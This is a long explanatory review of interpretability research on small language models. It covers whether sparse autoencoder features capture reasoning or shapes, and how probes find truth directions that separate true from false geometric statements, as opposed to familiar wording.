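In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used similar tests to check whether apparent reasoning features track reasoning. For each model and layer, they compared step-by-step solutions with general text and selected the 100 features whose strength differed most between the two. Many earlier studies would have called these reasoning features on that evidence.

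The researchers then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into 64-token passages of general text. In the main experiments, this made between 45% and 90% of the features respond, counting weak effects. Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, which is at the limit of the small range, had the highest rates, at 72% to 90%. In Gemma-2-2B, 56% of the features responded in one test and 43% in another, and only 1% or 2% responded strongly.

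Some features did not respond to inserted words. For each of these, Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to generate a hypothesis about what the feature detected and to write counterexamples. The counterexamples were texts without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. They examined 248 features this way in the main experiments, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

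According to Gemini's analysis, one of these features, at layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, detects technical, geometric and categorical words, such as "cube", "rectangle", "category" and "samples", and adverbs such as "accurately". A description of a sculpture made of a cube resting on a rectangle activated the feature, although the text contains no reasoning.

Calling this a shape feature instead would be a mistake. Ma and colleagues print three examples of reasoning for it, about online courses, an equation and language processing, and none mentions a shape. The feature was nearly inactive on a paraphrase about cutting a circular pie into twelve wedges. The sculpture text also contains "samples" and "accurately", so it doesn't establish that "cube" or "rectangle" alone would activate the feature. Each reading of the feature fits a few examples, but further examples contradict it.

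Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why autoencoders may learn features that track words rather than meanings. Suppose texts about a subject share one stable cue, such as a recurring word, while the rest of their content varies along many directions. The sparsity penalty removes weak components, so it keeps the cue, which is concentrated in one direction, and discards content of the same total size that is spread over many directions.

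With λ = 1, the autoencoder reduces a cue of strength 3 to 2.5, keeping about 69% of its squared size. If content of the same total size is spread at random over 100 perpendicular directions, a typical component has a strength of 0.3, below the cut-off of 0.5, and the autoencoder keeps only about 3% of the squared size on average. This calculation is idealised, and Ma and colleagues present their version as motivation for the experiments, not as a model of how autoencoders train. For polygons, the name is the obvious stable cue, while what people write about triangles ranges from proofs to road signs.

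In informal experiments with GPT-2 small, features that specialise in formulas, computer code or web addresses also seemed to respond to written form more than to subject matter, though the observations were not systematic. Researchers have studied the same question in a larger model. A geometry feature should respond to both "the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles" and "∠A + ∠B + ∠C = 180°", but not to an unrelated sum such as "12 + 5 + 3 = 20".

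A feature's strong response to a polygon's name counts against the claim that the feature represents the shape, but not against the claim that it represents the name. Ma and colleagues also point out that their results concern single features, and that a model could spread information about reasoning over many features. A model could spread information about side counts in the same way.

### Features that merge two properties

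The penalty can also make an autoencoder combine properties that a person would keep separate. Suppose a model represents "red" and "triangle" along perpendicular directions, and a red triangle has a strength of 1 on each. If the autoencoder uses a separate feature for each property, the penalty is 2λ. It could instead learn one "red triangle" feature that points halfway between the two directions. That feature would rebuild the same activation with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ.

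Merging takes more dictionary entries. Six shapes and five colours need 11 separate features but 30 merged ones. In a dictionary with thousands of entries, the extra entries may be worthwhile for combinations that occur often. Autoencoders trained on small artificial data sets that imitate pairs such as a shape and a colour learned mostly merged features, even when the strengths of the two properties varied independently.

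Whether this is an error is debatable. If every shape in the data comes with a colour, the data give no reason to treat shapes and colours as the basic units. The experiments also used networks with only two internal dimensions. In ordinary text, "triangle" often appears without a colour, so a separate triangle feature is more likely.

Sides and corners are harder to separate because a polygon always has equal numbers of both. An autoencoder can lower its penalty by merging "three-sided" and "three-cornered" without losing accuracy. A feature that passed all the tests above might still represent the number of corners rather than sides. Phrases such as "a three-legged star" would not help much, since they introduce other shapes with counts of their own.

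### When one curve needs several features

A language model can represent a property such as the day of the week as a curve, which no single direction can fully capture. Engels and colleagues looked for such cases in GPT-2 small, using autoencoders that Bloom had trained. They grouped the dictionary vectors into 1,000 clusters by how similar their directions were. For each cluster, they rebuilt the model's activations from that cluster's features alone, then examined the directions along which the reconstructions varied most.

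At layer 7, one cluster contained the days of the week in order around a circle, so that Sunday was next to Monday. A second contained a circle for the months, and a third contained one for the years of the 20th century. Engels and colleagues identified these circles by eye, but the three clusters also ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a statistical score for structures that don't break down into simpler parts.

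An autoencoder divides a circle among several features for the same reason that it merges colours and shapes. On a circle with a radius of 1, two perpendicular vectors can reach any point in the quarter circle between them, but the point halfway between them requires a strength of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total. A feature that points directly at that point requires a total strength of only 1. Training therefore favours several features with similar directions, such as one for each day on a circle of days, and looking at any one of them would not reveal the circle.

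Engels and colleagues describe the weekdays as lying at the corners of a heptagon, but this arrangement is not evidence that the model has learned anything about heptagons. It also doesn't mean that GPT-2 can calculate with weekdays. GPT-2 got 8 of 49 right on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, where guessing would get about 7. The larger models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B got 31 and 29 right, and interventions on their circular representations of weekdays changed their answers.

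Under their definitions, a representation with several dimensions is reducible if it splits into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as separate directions for dog breeds. If a model gives each polygon its own unrelated direction, as in the dog breed example, single features can describe the polygons fully. If the polygons lie along a curve in order of side count, single features would not capture that order.

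A researcher could test this in GPT-2 small by collecting the features that respond to the six common names, rebuilding the activations from those features alone, and checking whether the hexagon falls between the pentagon and the heptagon. Engels and colleagues do not report a polygon curve and say it is unclear why their search found so few interpretable structures. Weekdays are also a much easier case than polygons because texts often mention them in order.

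In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research uses the weekday circle to argue that superposition explains how a model can fit many directions into a limited space, but not why related features lie where they do. Apollo Research thinks these positions are likely to matter for what the model computes.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, which the interpretability company published in 2026, describes how autoencoders represent curved structures. Goodfire first trained autoencoders on artificial data that contained structures such as spheres and Möbius strips. Depending on how many features an autoencoder could use, it did one of three things, which are easiest to explain with an imaginary curve for side counts:

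- In shattering, each polygon has its own feature.
- In compact capture, a few features act as coordinates for the whole curve, and their combined strengths identify the polygon.
- In dilution, the features overlap, so that one might cover triangles and squares while another covers squares, pentagons and hexagons.

Goodfire found dilution in activations from real networks. In its temperature example, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" covers one end of a curve and a feature for extreme heat covers the other. Each label is reasonable, but neither refers to a temperature scale. A feature for small side counts could similarly be labelled "simple shapes", and a researcher searching the catalogue for side counts would overlook it.

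Goodfire therefore grouped features by their activation patterns instead of by how similar their vectors are, and recovered several curves in Llama 3.1 8B. That model is twice the size of the largest small models, so the method still needs testing on a model such as GPT-2 small. Goodfire later introduced an alternative to the usual autoencoder. It gives a concept several dimensions from the start instead of a single line.

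Another of Goodfire's studies of Llama 3.1 8B suggests how a model might get from a name to a number. According to Goodfire, the model finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It represents these numbers with circles in activation space. Engels and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B uses a circle of months for similar questions. That sounds like a different method, but a model could read the month from one circle and then do the addition on others. If a small model converted "heptagon" to 7 in the same way, the side count might appear among its number features, and a search of only the features with shape words in their labels would miss it.

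## How do true and false geometric statements differ inside a model?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how a model's activations differ between true and false statements about shapes. For general facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, the activations for true and false sentences separate in small models, and much of the separation lies along one direction. The same methods would work on sentences about polygons, but some methods are more likely to give misleading results there because these sentences combine so few names and numbers.

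### Minimal pairs

"A triangle has three sides" and "The moon is made of cheese" differ in truth, but also in subject and wording, so a probe could separate them by subject or wording alone. A minimal pair avoids most of this problem by changing only one content word.

The 36 sentences that combine six polygon names with six numbers contain 60 minimal pairs. Thirty pairs differ in the number, as in "A triangle has three sides" and "A triangle has four sides", and the other 30 differ in the shape, as in "A triangle has three sides" and "A square has three sides".

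For pair n, let xₙ⁺ be the activation for the true sentence and xₙ⁻ the activation for the false one, both from the same layer and the same token. Their difference is

dₙ = xₙ⁺ − xₙ⁻

Anything the two sentences contribute equally cancels out, leaving the effect of the changed word and the effect of truth, if there is one. The effect of the word varies from pair to pair, since swapping "three" for "four" is not the same as swapping "six" for "eight", but an effect of truth should point in roughly the same direction in every pair.

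### Three ways to find a truth direction

The simplest method is to average the differences over all N pairs:

t = (1/N) Σₙ dₙ

This equals the mean activation of the true sentences minus that of the false ones, counting each sentence once for every pair it belongs to. Marks and Tegmark used such a difference of means in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), an early study of truth directions.

A logistic probe instead learns a weight vector w and a constant b that turn an activation into a probability:

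P(true | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

This classifier is the two-class version of the one used for side counts. Unlike the difference of means, it gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. But, as with side counts, it can easily memorise a small set of sentences.

The third method looks for the main axis of the pair differences. The researcher stacks the differences as the rows of a matrix D and applies singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors the matrix as

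D = UΣVᵀ

The first column of V is the unit vector v₁ that maximises Σₙ (v·dₙ)². It gives the line along which the differences are largest overall. Squaring removes the signs, so the researcher can find this line without knowing which sentence in each pair is true. The researcher has to determine separately which end of the line corresponds to true sentences.

Each method produces a direction v, which gives each sentence a score v·x. The usual summary of these scores is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores above a randomly chosen false one. If two true sentences score 5 and 3 and two false ones score 4 and 1, the true sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC near 0 means that the scores separate the two groups well but rank the false sentences higher.

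### Why adding a shape and a number is not enough

Suppose a sentence's score is just a term for its shape plus a term for its number. This table uses invented values of 2 for "triangle", 5 for "square", 1 for "three" and 3 for "four".

| | three sides | four sides |
|---|---|---|
| **Triangle** | 2 + 1 = 3 (true) | 2 + 3 = 5 (false) |
| **Square** | 5 + 1 = 6 (false) | 5 + 3 = 8 (true) |

The two true sentences total 11, and so do the two false ones. The totals match whatever the values are, because both contain each of the four terms exactly once. If a threshold had both true sentences above it and both false ones below it, the true total would be larger, so no threshold can separate them.

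Such a score always has an AUC of exactly 0.5, but its accuracy can be higher. With a threshold of 7, the scores in the table classify three of the four sentences correctly. An accuracy of 75% on this kind of set is therefore no evidence that the model has combined the shape with the number.

The argument applies to linear probes. If an activation is the sum of a constant vector, a shape vector and a number vector, then its score along any direction is a constant plus a shape term plus a number term. Scores of this form can't separate the true sentences from the false ones. If a linear probe separates all four sentences correctly, the activation must therefore contain something that depends on the shape and the number together, and the probe must be detecting more than which words are present.

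The difference of means works well here. When the activation is a plain sum, true and false statements have the same mean activation, so the difference is zero.

SVD is less safe than averaging. Suppose changing "three" to "four" moves the activation by 3 units along one direction, and truth moves it by 1 unit along a perpendicular direction. With the number direction written first, the true-minus-false difference is (−3, 1) for the triangle pair and (3, 1) for the square pair. Their average is (0, 1), which is the truth direction. But the squared components sum to 18 along the number direction and 2 along the truth direction, so SVD picks the number direction, where the AUC is 0.5.

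Using all six numbers helps if their vectors are equally far apart, because the number differences then spread over five directions. The truth component would only need to be about 45% as long as the number component for SVD to find it. If the number vectors lie along a line, the truth component would again have to be longer than a typical number difference. General facts are easier because their answers are hundreds of different words with little in common, so good results with SVD on those facts don't guarantee that it would work on polygons.

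Separating the four sentences would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because a logistic probe would fit the opposite labelling equally well. With two shapes and two numbers, labelling the sentences as if triangles had four sides and squares had three gives the same line with its ends swapped.

This matters because models seem to encode many combinations that have no obvious use. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an online forum discussion, describes experiments that tested whether linear probes can read such combinations. One example is whether a text either begins with "Alice" or contains "not", but not both. The probes succeeded on Llama-2-13B, a larger model.

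The evidence from a small model is weaker. A participant reported that probes of Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million parameters, exceeded the 75% baseline only in the last layer and at one stage of training. Another participant suggested that traces of combinations such as "triangle with three" arise by accident, because a model computes one property slightly differently when another is present. If so, a probe could use such a trace even if nothing in the model marked the sentence as true.

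### How a model could compute the combination

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, prove a similar result for a tiny model with one attention layer and no feed-forward part. At the answer word, the model's vector is a sum of contributions from the subject and the answer, so no linear probe can separate true statements from false ones. Normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard length, makes a linear separation possible.

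As a simplified example of the mechanism, suppose the vector at the number word contains a fixed part of length 3. The layer subtracts a marker for the shape in the sentence and adds a marker for the shape that the number suggests. After "triangle" and "three", the two triangle markers cancel, leaving only the fixed part. After "triangle" and "four", a square marker and a negative triangle marker remain as well. If their sum has length 4 and is perpendicular to the fixed part, the whole vector has length 5 instead of 3.

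Before normalisation, both sentences score 3 along the fixed direction. Rescaling both vectors to length 1 changes the scores to 3/3 = 1 for the true sentence and 3/5 = 0.6 for the false one, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them even though the layer only added and subtracted markers.

Ravfogel and colleagues also suggest why training would produce such a mechanism. If false statements tend to appear near other false statements, a model can predict the next statement better by representing whether the last one was true. They trained small models on sequences of two made-up facts that were either both correct or both random. When 99% of the sequences were correct, a one-layer model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training data, but true and false sequences became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches.

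The same two stages appeared when they trained models with two to nine layers on sentences from CounterFact, the collection of general facts that Vicidomini used to measure know-rates. By the end of training, the last layer separated true and false sentences almost perfectly. These models saw sentences about only one relation at a time, such as where people work, and the researchers had deliberately paired true sentences with true ones and false with false.

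It is less certain that ordinary text has this pattern. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed news articles with labelled events and found that two events from one article were both "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But this label normally marks events that the article presents as not having happened, such as a strike that unions called off. An accurate article can contain many such events, so their clustering is weak evidence that false statements cluster.

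A test on the larger model Llama 3 8B supports the idea more directly. The model gave the correct answer to a sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower when it followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possibility and don't expect it to apply unchanged to real models, which have feed-forward layers that could combine a shape and a number in other ways.

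### Why the final full stop matters

The activations have to come from a point where the sentence is complete enough to be true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) splits each statement just before the words that make it true or false. For example, it splits "The city of Riga is in Latvia." after "in", so the second part is "Latvia" and the full stop.

Vicidomini builds each sentence from a prompt, an answer and a full stop, and reads the activation at the full stop. Without the full stop, the last token would be the answer. The final activation for "The number of sides of a triangle is three" would start from the embedding of "three", and the one for the false version would start from the embedding of "four". The difference between the two activations would then contain the whole difference between the two words, whether or not the model represented which one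 was right.

When the true and false sentences both end in a full stop, their final tokens are identical, so the token embeddings cancel in the difference between them. Any remaining difference must have reached the full stop from earlier words through attention. Including the full stop changes the direction considerably. Vicidomini found a cosine similarity of 0.474 between the directions with and without it, an angle of about 62 degrees.

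*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) also uses activations from the final token. It uses this token because Marks and Tegmark had swapped activations between runs and found that models encode a statement's truth there.

"A triangle has three sides" ends in the same word as its false counterpart, so the full stop matters less for this wording. It still helps, because it rules out continuations such as "A triangle has two sides of equal length". But attention can copy information about the number to the full stop, so the test with triangles and squares is still necessary.

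### One axis in Qwen2.5-1.5B

The most detailed measurement in a small model comes from Part I of *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a July 2026 preprint by Vicidomini, an independent researcher. He used SVD to find the main axis of the pair differences in Qwen2.5-1.5B and compared it with a full probe, which can use every direction in the activation. He tested on pairs not used for fitting.

| Material | AUC of one axis | AUC of a full probe | Gap |
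|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of familiar facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Mixed material | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The familiar facts covered subjects such as capitals, chemical symbols, authors and currencies. CounterFact is harder, and Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completes only 32% of the prompts in it. The axis scored between 0.616 and 0.876 on CounterFact across the 14 small models in Part II of the preprint, so Qwen2.5-1.5B is not unusual.

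One direction gives an AUC of 0.938, which random guessing would be very unlikely to produce. A model of this size can therefore encode at the full stop whether an earlier answer fits its subject, at least for common facts. True and false sentences about polygons may separate too.

Vicidomini concludes that truth is essentially one-dimensional for facts the model knows. He looked for additional structure in several ways and found little. For example, a classifier that used the axis scores from all the layers had an AUC of 0.923 on the familiar pairs, slightly below the 0.938 from the best single layer. On harder material, the classifier's AUC was 0.642, compared with 0.627 for the single layer.

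The full probe's results suggest that the conclusion is too strong. On the familiar pairs, the main axis ranked the false sentence above the true one in 6.2% of comparisons, while the full probe did so in only 1.1%. Information outside the main axis evidently helps distinguish true sentences from false ones. But with only 45 pairs, the axis score has a sampling error of about 0.03 by a standard formula, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

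Vicidomini also argues that the gap grows as the model's knowledge decreases, but the table's three rows are weak evidence for this. The increase from 0.051 to 0.062 is well within the sampling error. The gap on mixed material is large, but this may be because a single axis has to work for several kinds of sentence, which could lower its score even if the model's knowledge were complete. Vicidomini accepts that this mixing contributes to the gap.

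The drop in the axis score from 0.938 to 0.792 is much larger than the sampling error. It fits the idea that true and false sentences separate less clearly when the model doesn't know the facts. But the two sets also differ in subject and wording, so knowledge may not explain the whole drop. The heptagon, a rare polygon, would be a useful test case.

### What happens when the sentence contains "not"

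Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth, so a direction that tracks truth should rank "A triangle does not have four sides" above "A triangle does not have three sides". Vicidomini's axis, derived from affirmative sentences, had an AUC of 0.079 on negated sentences, which means it ranked the false sentence above the true one in about 92% of comparisons. A direction derived from both affirmative and negated sentences reached an AUC of 0.954.

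Bürger and colleagues had already explained this pattern in larger models. Earlier researchers had found that classifiers trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, and it was unclear whether models had one truth direction or several. Bürger and colleagues proposed that an activation is approximately

x ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose meaning depends on polarity.

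For polygons, the product τ·p is 1 whenever the shape and the number match, whether or not the sentence contains "not". The last column of the table gives each sentence's score along an axis fitted only on affirmative sentences, assuming t_P is twice as long as t_G and perpendicular to it.

| Sentence | True? | Do shape and number match? | Score on the affirmative axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A triangle has three sides. | Yes | Yes | 5 |
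| A triangle has four sides. | No | No | −5 |
| A triangle does not have three sides. | No | Yes | 3 |
| A triangle does not have four sides. | Yes | No | −3 |

The affirmative axis is the sum t_G + t_P, because truth and matching always go together in sentences without "not". In negated sentences they conflict, and the gap between true and false sentences along this axis is proportional to ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖². True negated sentences therefore score higher than false ones only if t_G is longer than t_P. An AUC as low as 0.079 suggests that matching had a stronger effect than truth on Vicidomini's activations, assuming that the formula also holds for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

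Using both affirmative and negated sentences solves this by separating t_G from t_P. According to the formula, the true mean minus the false mean is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative sentences and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. Adding these differences gives 4t_G, and subtracting the second from the first gives 4t_P. Bürger and colleagues fit both vectors by least squares, which gives the same answer when the data contain equal numbers of each kind of sentence.

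They tested this mainly on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with statements about six topics: city locations, Spanish vocabulary, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors' home countries, and scientific facts. The general direction separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. They found a similar pair of directions in other models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

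All these models are larger than the small models considered here, so Vicidomini's results on a model with 1.5 billion parameters are a useful check. His method also recovered nearly the same polarity direction as the supervised method of Bürger and colleagues, without using labels for which sentences were negated. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.959, which is an angle of about 16 degrees.

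Bürger and colleagues found that the two directions explained only about 10% of the variation in the original activations. The directions explained more than 60% of the variation that remained after the researchers removed the differences between topics and averaged over the statements in each group. A plot of raw polygon activations might therefore show no division between true and false sentences even if a clear truth direction existed.

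It is also uncertain whether t_G is a basic property in the model or, as a commenter on *Truth is Universal* asked, whether it might be a combination of other properties. A probe built on such a combination could fail when those properties stop occurring together. Ying (2026) argues that a model contains truth directions of differing generality, including some specific to one domain. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* reports that truth and falsehood are not encoded symmetrically, whereas the formula treats them as mirror images.

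### A direct test on shapes

None of these studies includes geometry as a topic. Bürger and colleagues may have included a few statements about shapes among their scientific facts, but they don't report separate results for those statements. *Forgotten Polygons* scores only the models' answers, so it provides no evidence about their activations.

The 36 polygon sentences and their 36 negations would be enough for a small test. A logistic probe's accuracy would show very little if the probe were fitted on all of them, because it could memorise the six correct combinations.

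A better test would leave two shapes and their numbers out of the fitting data. For example, a researcher could fit a direction on the triangle, square, pentagon and hexagon with the numbers three to six, then apply it to the heptagon and octagon with "seven" and "eight". A score that only added a shape term and a number term would have an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the four affirmative test sentences. If the direction tracks truth rather than whether the shape and number match, it should also rank the four negated sentences correctly.

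A random ordering of four sentences puts both true ones above both false ones one time in six, so it is easy to get them right by luck. But the researcher can average the results over all 15 ways to choose which two shapes to leave out. As a control, the researcher can also shuffle the numbers among the names, as for side-count probes. If the model only left accidental traces of each combination of name and number, the correct assignment should do no better than the shuffled ones.

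A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might separate true from false sentences along a different direction for each shape. A direction fitted on triangles and squares would then not work for octagons. The researcher could check for this by comparing the pair differences for a single shape across several wordings, such as "A triangle has three sides", "Every triangle has three sides" and "Triangles have three sides". Differences that agree within each shape but not between shapes would suggest separate encodings. Each wording would also need the shape-changed pairs, because the effect of swapping "three" for "four" would agree across all three sentences too.

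## Does the difference reflect truth or familiar wording?

The difference probably reflects both truth and familiar wording. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, internal directions distinguish possible events from impossible ones at least as well as sentence probability does, and sometimes much better. But true and false statements are harder to separate when the wording is unusual, and in one detailed account of how a truth signal could arise, "true" means whatever the training text stated most often. Nobody appears to have tested this on statements about shapes.

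### When the likely sentence is false

"Triangle" and "three" often occur together, so "four" is unexpected in "A triangle has four sides". The usual measure of unexpectedness is surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave the word before reading it. If a model gave "three" a probability of 0.5 and "four" a probability of 0.03, their surprisals would be 1 bit and about 5 bits. A direction that represented surprisal would separate true side counts from false ones without representing whether they are true.

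The earlier tests don't rule out familiar wording as the explanation. Surprisal depends on the shape and the number together, so it passes the test with triangles and squares. A surprisal direction fitted on four shapes should also work on the other two. To distinguish truth from familiarity, researchers need pairs in which the false sentence is more familiar than the true one.

| True | False | Why the false sentence may seem familiar |
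|---|---|---|
| A triangle does not have four sides. | A triangle does not have three sides. | "Triangle" and "three" often occur together |
| A hexagon has nine diagonals. | A hexagon has six diagonals. | "Hexagon" and "six" often occur together |
| Doubling a square's sides quadruples its area. | Doubling a square's sides doubles its area. | Many people make this mistake |
| A triangle has fewer than nineteen sides. | A triangle has fewer than three sides. | People rarely compare triangles with the number nineteen |

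Diagonal counts are especially useful. Each corner of a polygon with n sides is joined by diagonals to n − 3 other corners. Adding these up over all n corners counts every diagonal twice, so the polygon has n(n − 3)/2 diagonals. A hexagon has 9, a heptagon 14 and an octagon 20. The pentagon is no use here because it has five sides and five diagonals.

A small model may get these facts wrong. If it answers that a hexagon has six diagonals, a direction that ranks "six" above "nine" might be tracking that mistaken answer. The researcher should therefore test the model first and keep only the facts it gets right. The researcher should also measure how familiar each sentence is, because the table's last column is only a guess. The most informative pairs are those in which the model gives the false sentence a higher probability than the true one. If a direction still ranks most of these pairs correctly,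 sentence probability can't explain its success.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini's direction fitted on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones, but a direction fitted on both worked well. This counts against word association as the whole explanation, but less clearly against sentence probability. A model that handles "not" correctly should assign "three" a lower probability after "A triangle does not have" than after "A triangle has", so the true sentence might also be the more probable one.

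### Clues within the test sentences

The true sentences in a data set may simply differ from the false ones in wording. Garg tested this on the statements from *The Geometry of Truth*, using the same kind of baseline as for place names. He fitted classifiers to the words, word pairs and short character strings in each statement, without using a language model.

On nine of the eleven data sets, the classifiers' accuracy was between 0.45 and 0.65, where guessing gives about 0.5. On the other two, which compare numbers, accuracy was 0.99 for "larger than" statements and 0.97 for "smaller than" statements. These are easy because each number provides a separate clue. A large first number and a small second number both make "x is larger than y" more likely to be true, so a classifier can add the clues. In a statement about side counts, neither "triangle" nor "three" is a clue by itself.

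Garg also fitted classifiers on one kind of statement and tested them on another. The table compares their accuracy with the published accuracy of probes on two Llama-2 models, which are much larger than the models considered here.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Wording only | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of number comparison | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
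| Cities, affirmative and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Affirmative cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows show that the probes detected something that the wording of the sentences used to fit them could not provide. In the last row, the wording classifier got every answer wrong because the clues reverse. A large first number makes "larger than" true and "smaller than" false. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe did almost as badly, so it had probably learned much the same clue.

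These results are weaker evidence against familiarity. Garg's classifiers learned only from the test statements, so they had no information about how often "triangle" and "three" occur together in a language model's training text. Their near-chance accuracy rules out clues within the data set, but true translations may still be more familiar to the model than false ones. The second row is some evidence against this, because a direction that tracked only word association should fail on negated translations. For polygons, a stronger baseline would give the wording classifier counts from a large text collection, such as how many pages contain both "hexagon" and "six sides".

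### What happens when the wording becomes strange

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) from Meta and the University of Zurich made statements less like ordinary text while trying to preserve their content. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and changed the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda in *Star Wars*. "A triangle has three sides" would become something like "Three sides, a triangle has." They also negated statements, which reverses their truth value.

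To measure how unusual each version was, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here uᵢ is token i and N is the number of tokens. If a model gave every token in a sentence a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, Haller and colleagues confirmed that statements with high perplexity contained word sequences that were rarer in that text.

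The researchers tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and fitted new probes for each altered version. This matters because an old probe might fail on text with typing errors even if the model still separated true from false in another direction. Probes of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements about subjects such as cities and animals. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, for both linear and non-linear probes. It fell faster when the researchers asked the model directly whether each statement was true.

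The decline varied greatly between models. It was measured on a standardised scale where 0 means no decline. Gemma-3 4B, which is at the limit of the small range, scored −0.07, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored −1.53. Small models are therefore not necessarily the most sensitive to wording.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models rely on superficial resemblance to their training text. The results support this, but they don't show that the probes were detecting likelihood. A typing error makes "triangle" unfamiliar and may also split it into different tokens, so the model may fail to retrieve anything about triangles. True and false sentences would then become harder to separate even if the original direction tracked truth perfectly. A direct test of the likelihood explanation would compare the perplexity of true and false statements, but the study averaged perplexity over all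 the statements.

The effect of translation doesn't fit a simple explanation based on familiar wording, because translation lowered the AUC considerably without measurably raising perplexity. However, perplexity may not be comparable across languages, since a French word can split into more tokens, and the later tokens in a word are often easy to predict.

Negation changed neither perplexity nor the non-linear probe's AUC. But the researchers fitted a new probe on the negated statements, so the unchanged AUC may reflect word association rather than truth. A probe trained only on negated polygon sentences could score well by learning that a matching shape and number mean "false".

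The study also included TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Before any changes, the non-linear probe's AUC for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was at least 0.75 on all four data sets, so it could distinguish many popular errors from correct answers. This is some evidence that the probe doesn't rely only on familiarity. But it was trained on other TruthfulQA answers, so it may have used clues the answers share, such as cautious wording.

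### Unlikely and impossible events

Sentence probability is a poor guide to what is possible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, by Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, reports conditions in which all the models tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance at telling impossible events from unlikely ones. The models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than to a possible but unusual alternative, apparently because brakes are related to cars. A geometric version might compare "The diameter drew the circle" with "The plumber drew the circle".

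Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, asked whether activations make the distinction more reliably. They used four categories:

- Probable events are possible and common, such as cooling a drink with ice.
- Improbable events are possible but uncommon, such as cooling a drink with snow.
- Impossible events break a law of nature, such as cooling a drink with fire.
- Inconceivable events involve a basic error of meaning, such as cooling a drink with yesterday.

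Lepori and colleagues found a direction for each pair of categories by averaging the differences between activations at the full stop. Researchers use the same difference-of-means method to find truth directions. The sentences came from an earlier study, which estimated that all four categories occur about equally often in natural text, so the directions are less likely to reflect only how common the sentences are.

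The researchers then tested the directions on three other data sets. Each test involved matching two sentences to their categories, so guessing would be right half the time. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions did at least as well as sentence probability on every available comparison. They also transferred to new kinds of impossibility, such as a person being born with wings.

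Two kinds of sentence pair test the familiarity explanation more directly. In one kind, both sentences contain the same words, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", so word counts can't distinguish them. The directions and sentence probability both did well on these pairs. In the other kind, the impossible sentence contains the more closely related word. For example, a microscope funds scientific research in the impossible sentence, and a traveller funds it in the possible one. Sentence probability was systematically wrong on these pairs, while the directions still worked. This is good evidence that activations can contain more than how likely the text was.

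The result holds for two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, but not for GPT-2. In models below 2 billion parameters, including all four sizes of GPT-2, the directions did worse, and sentence probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable events. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), a press release about the study, reports roughly 85% accuracy even on similar categories such as improbable and impossible. It attributes this result to models "of sufficient size", so the figure should not be applied to GPT-2.

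Size may not be the only reason for the difference. Four of the six models below 2 billion parameters are versions of GPT-2 from 2019, while all the larger ones are much newer and were trained on more text. Vicidomini also found that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model below this size, can separate true from false statements about familiar facts, although that is a different task.

### Where a four-sided triangle would fall

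Geometric events that resemble the four categories are easy to write. For example, a sentence could describe someone tiling a floor with squares (probable), triangles (improbable), regular pentagons (impossible) or Tuesdays (inconceivable). Regular pentagons can't tile a flat floor because each corner measures 108 degrees, so three corners around a point leave a 36-degree gap that is too small for a fourth. Tiling a floor with them would break a law of mathematics, whereas Lepori and colleagues define impossible events by laws of nature.

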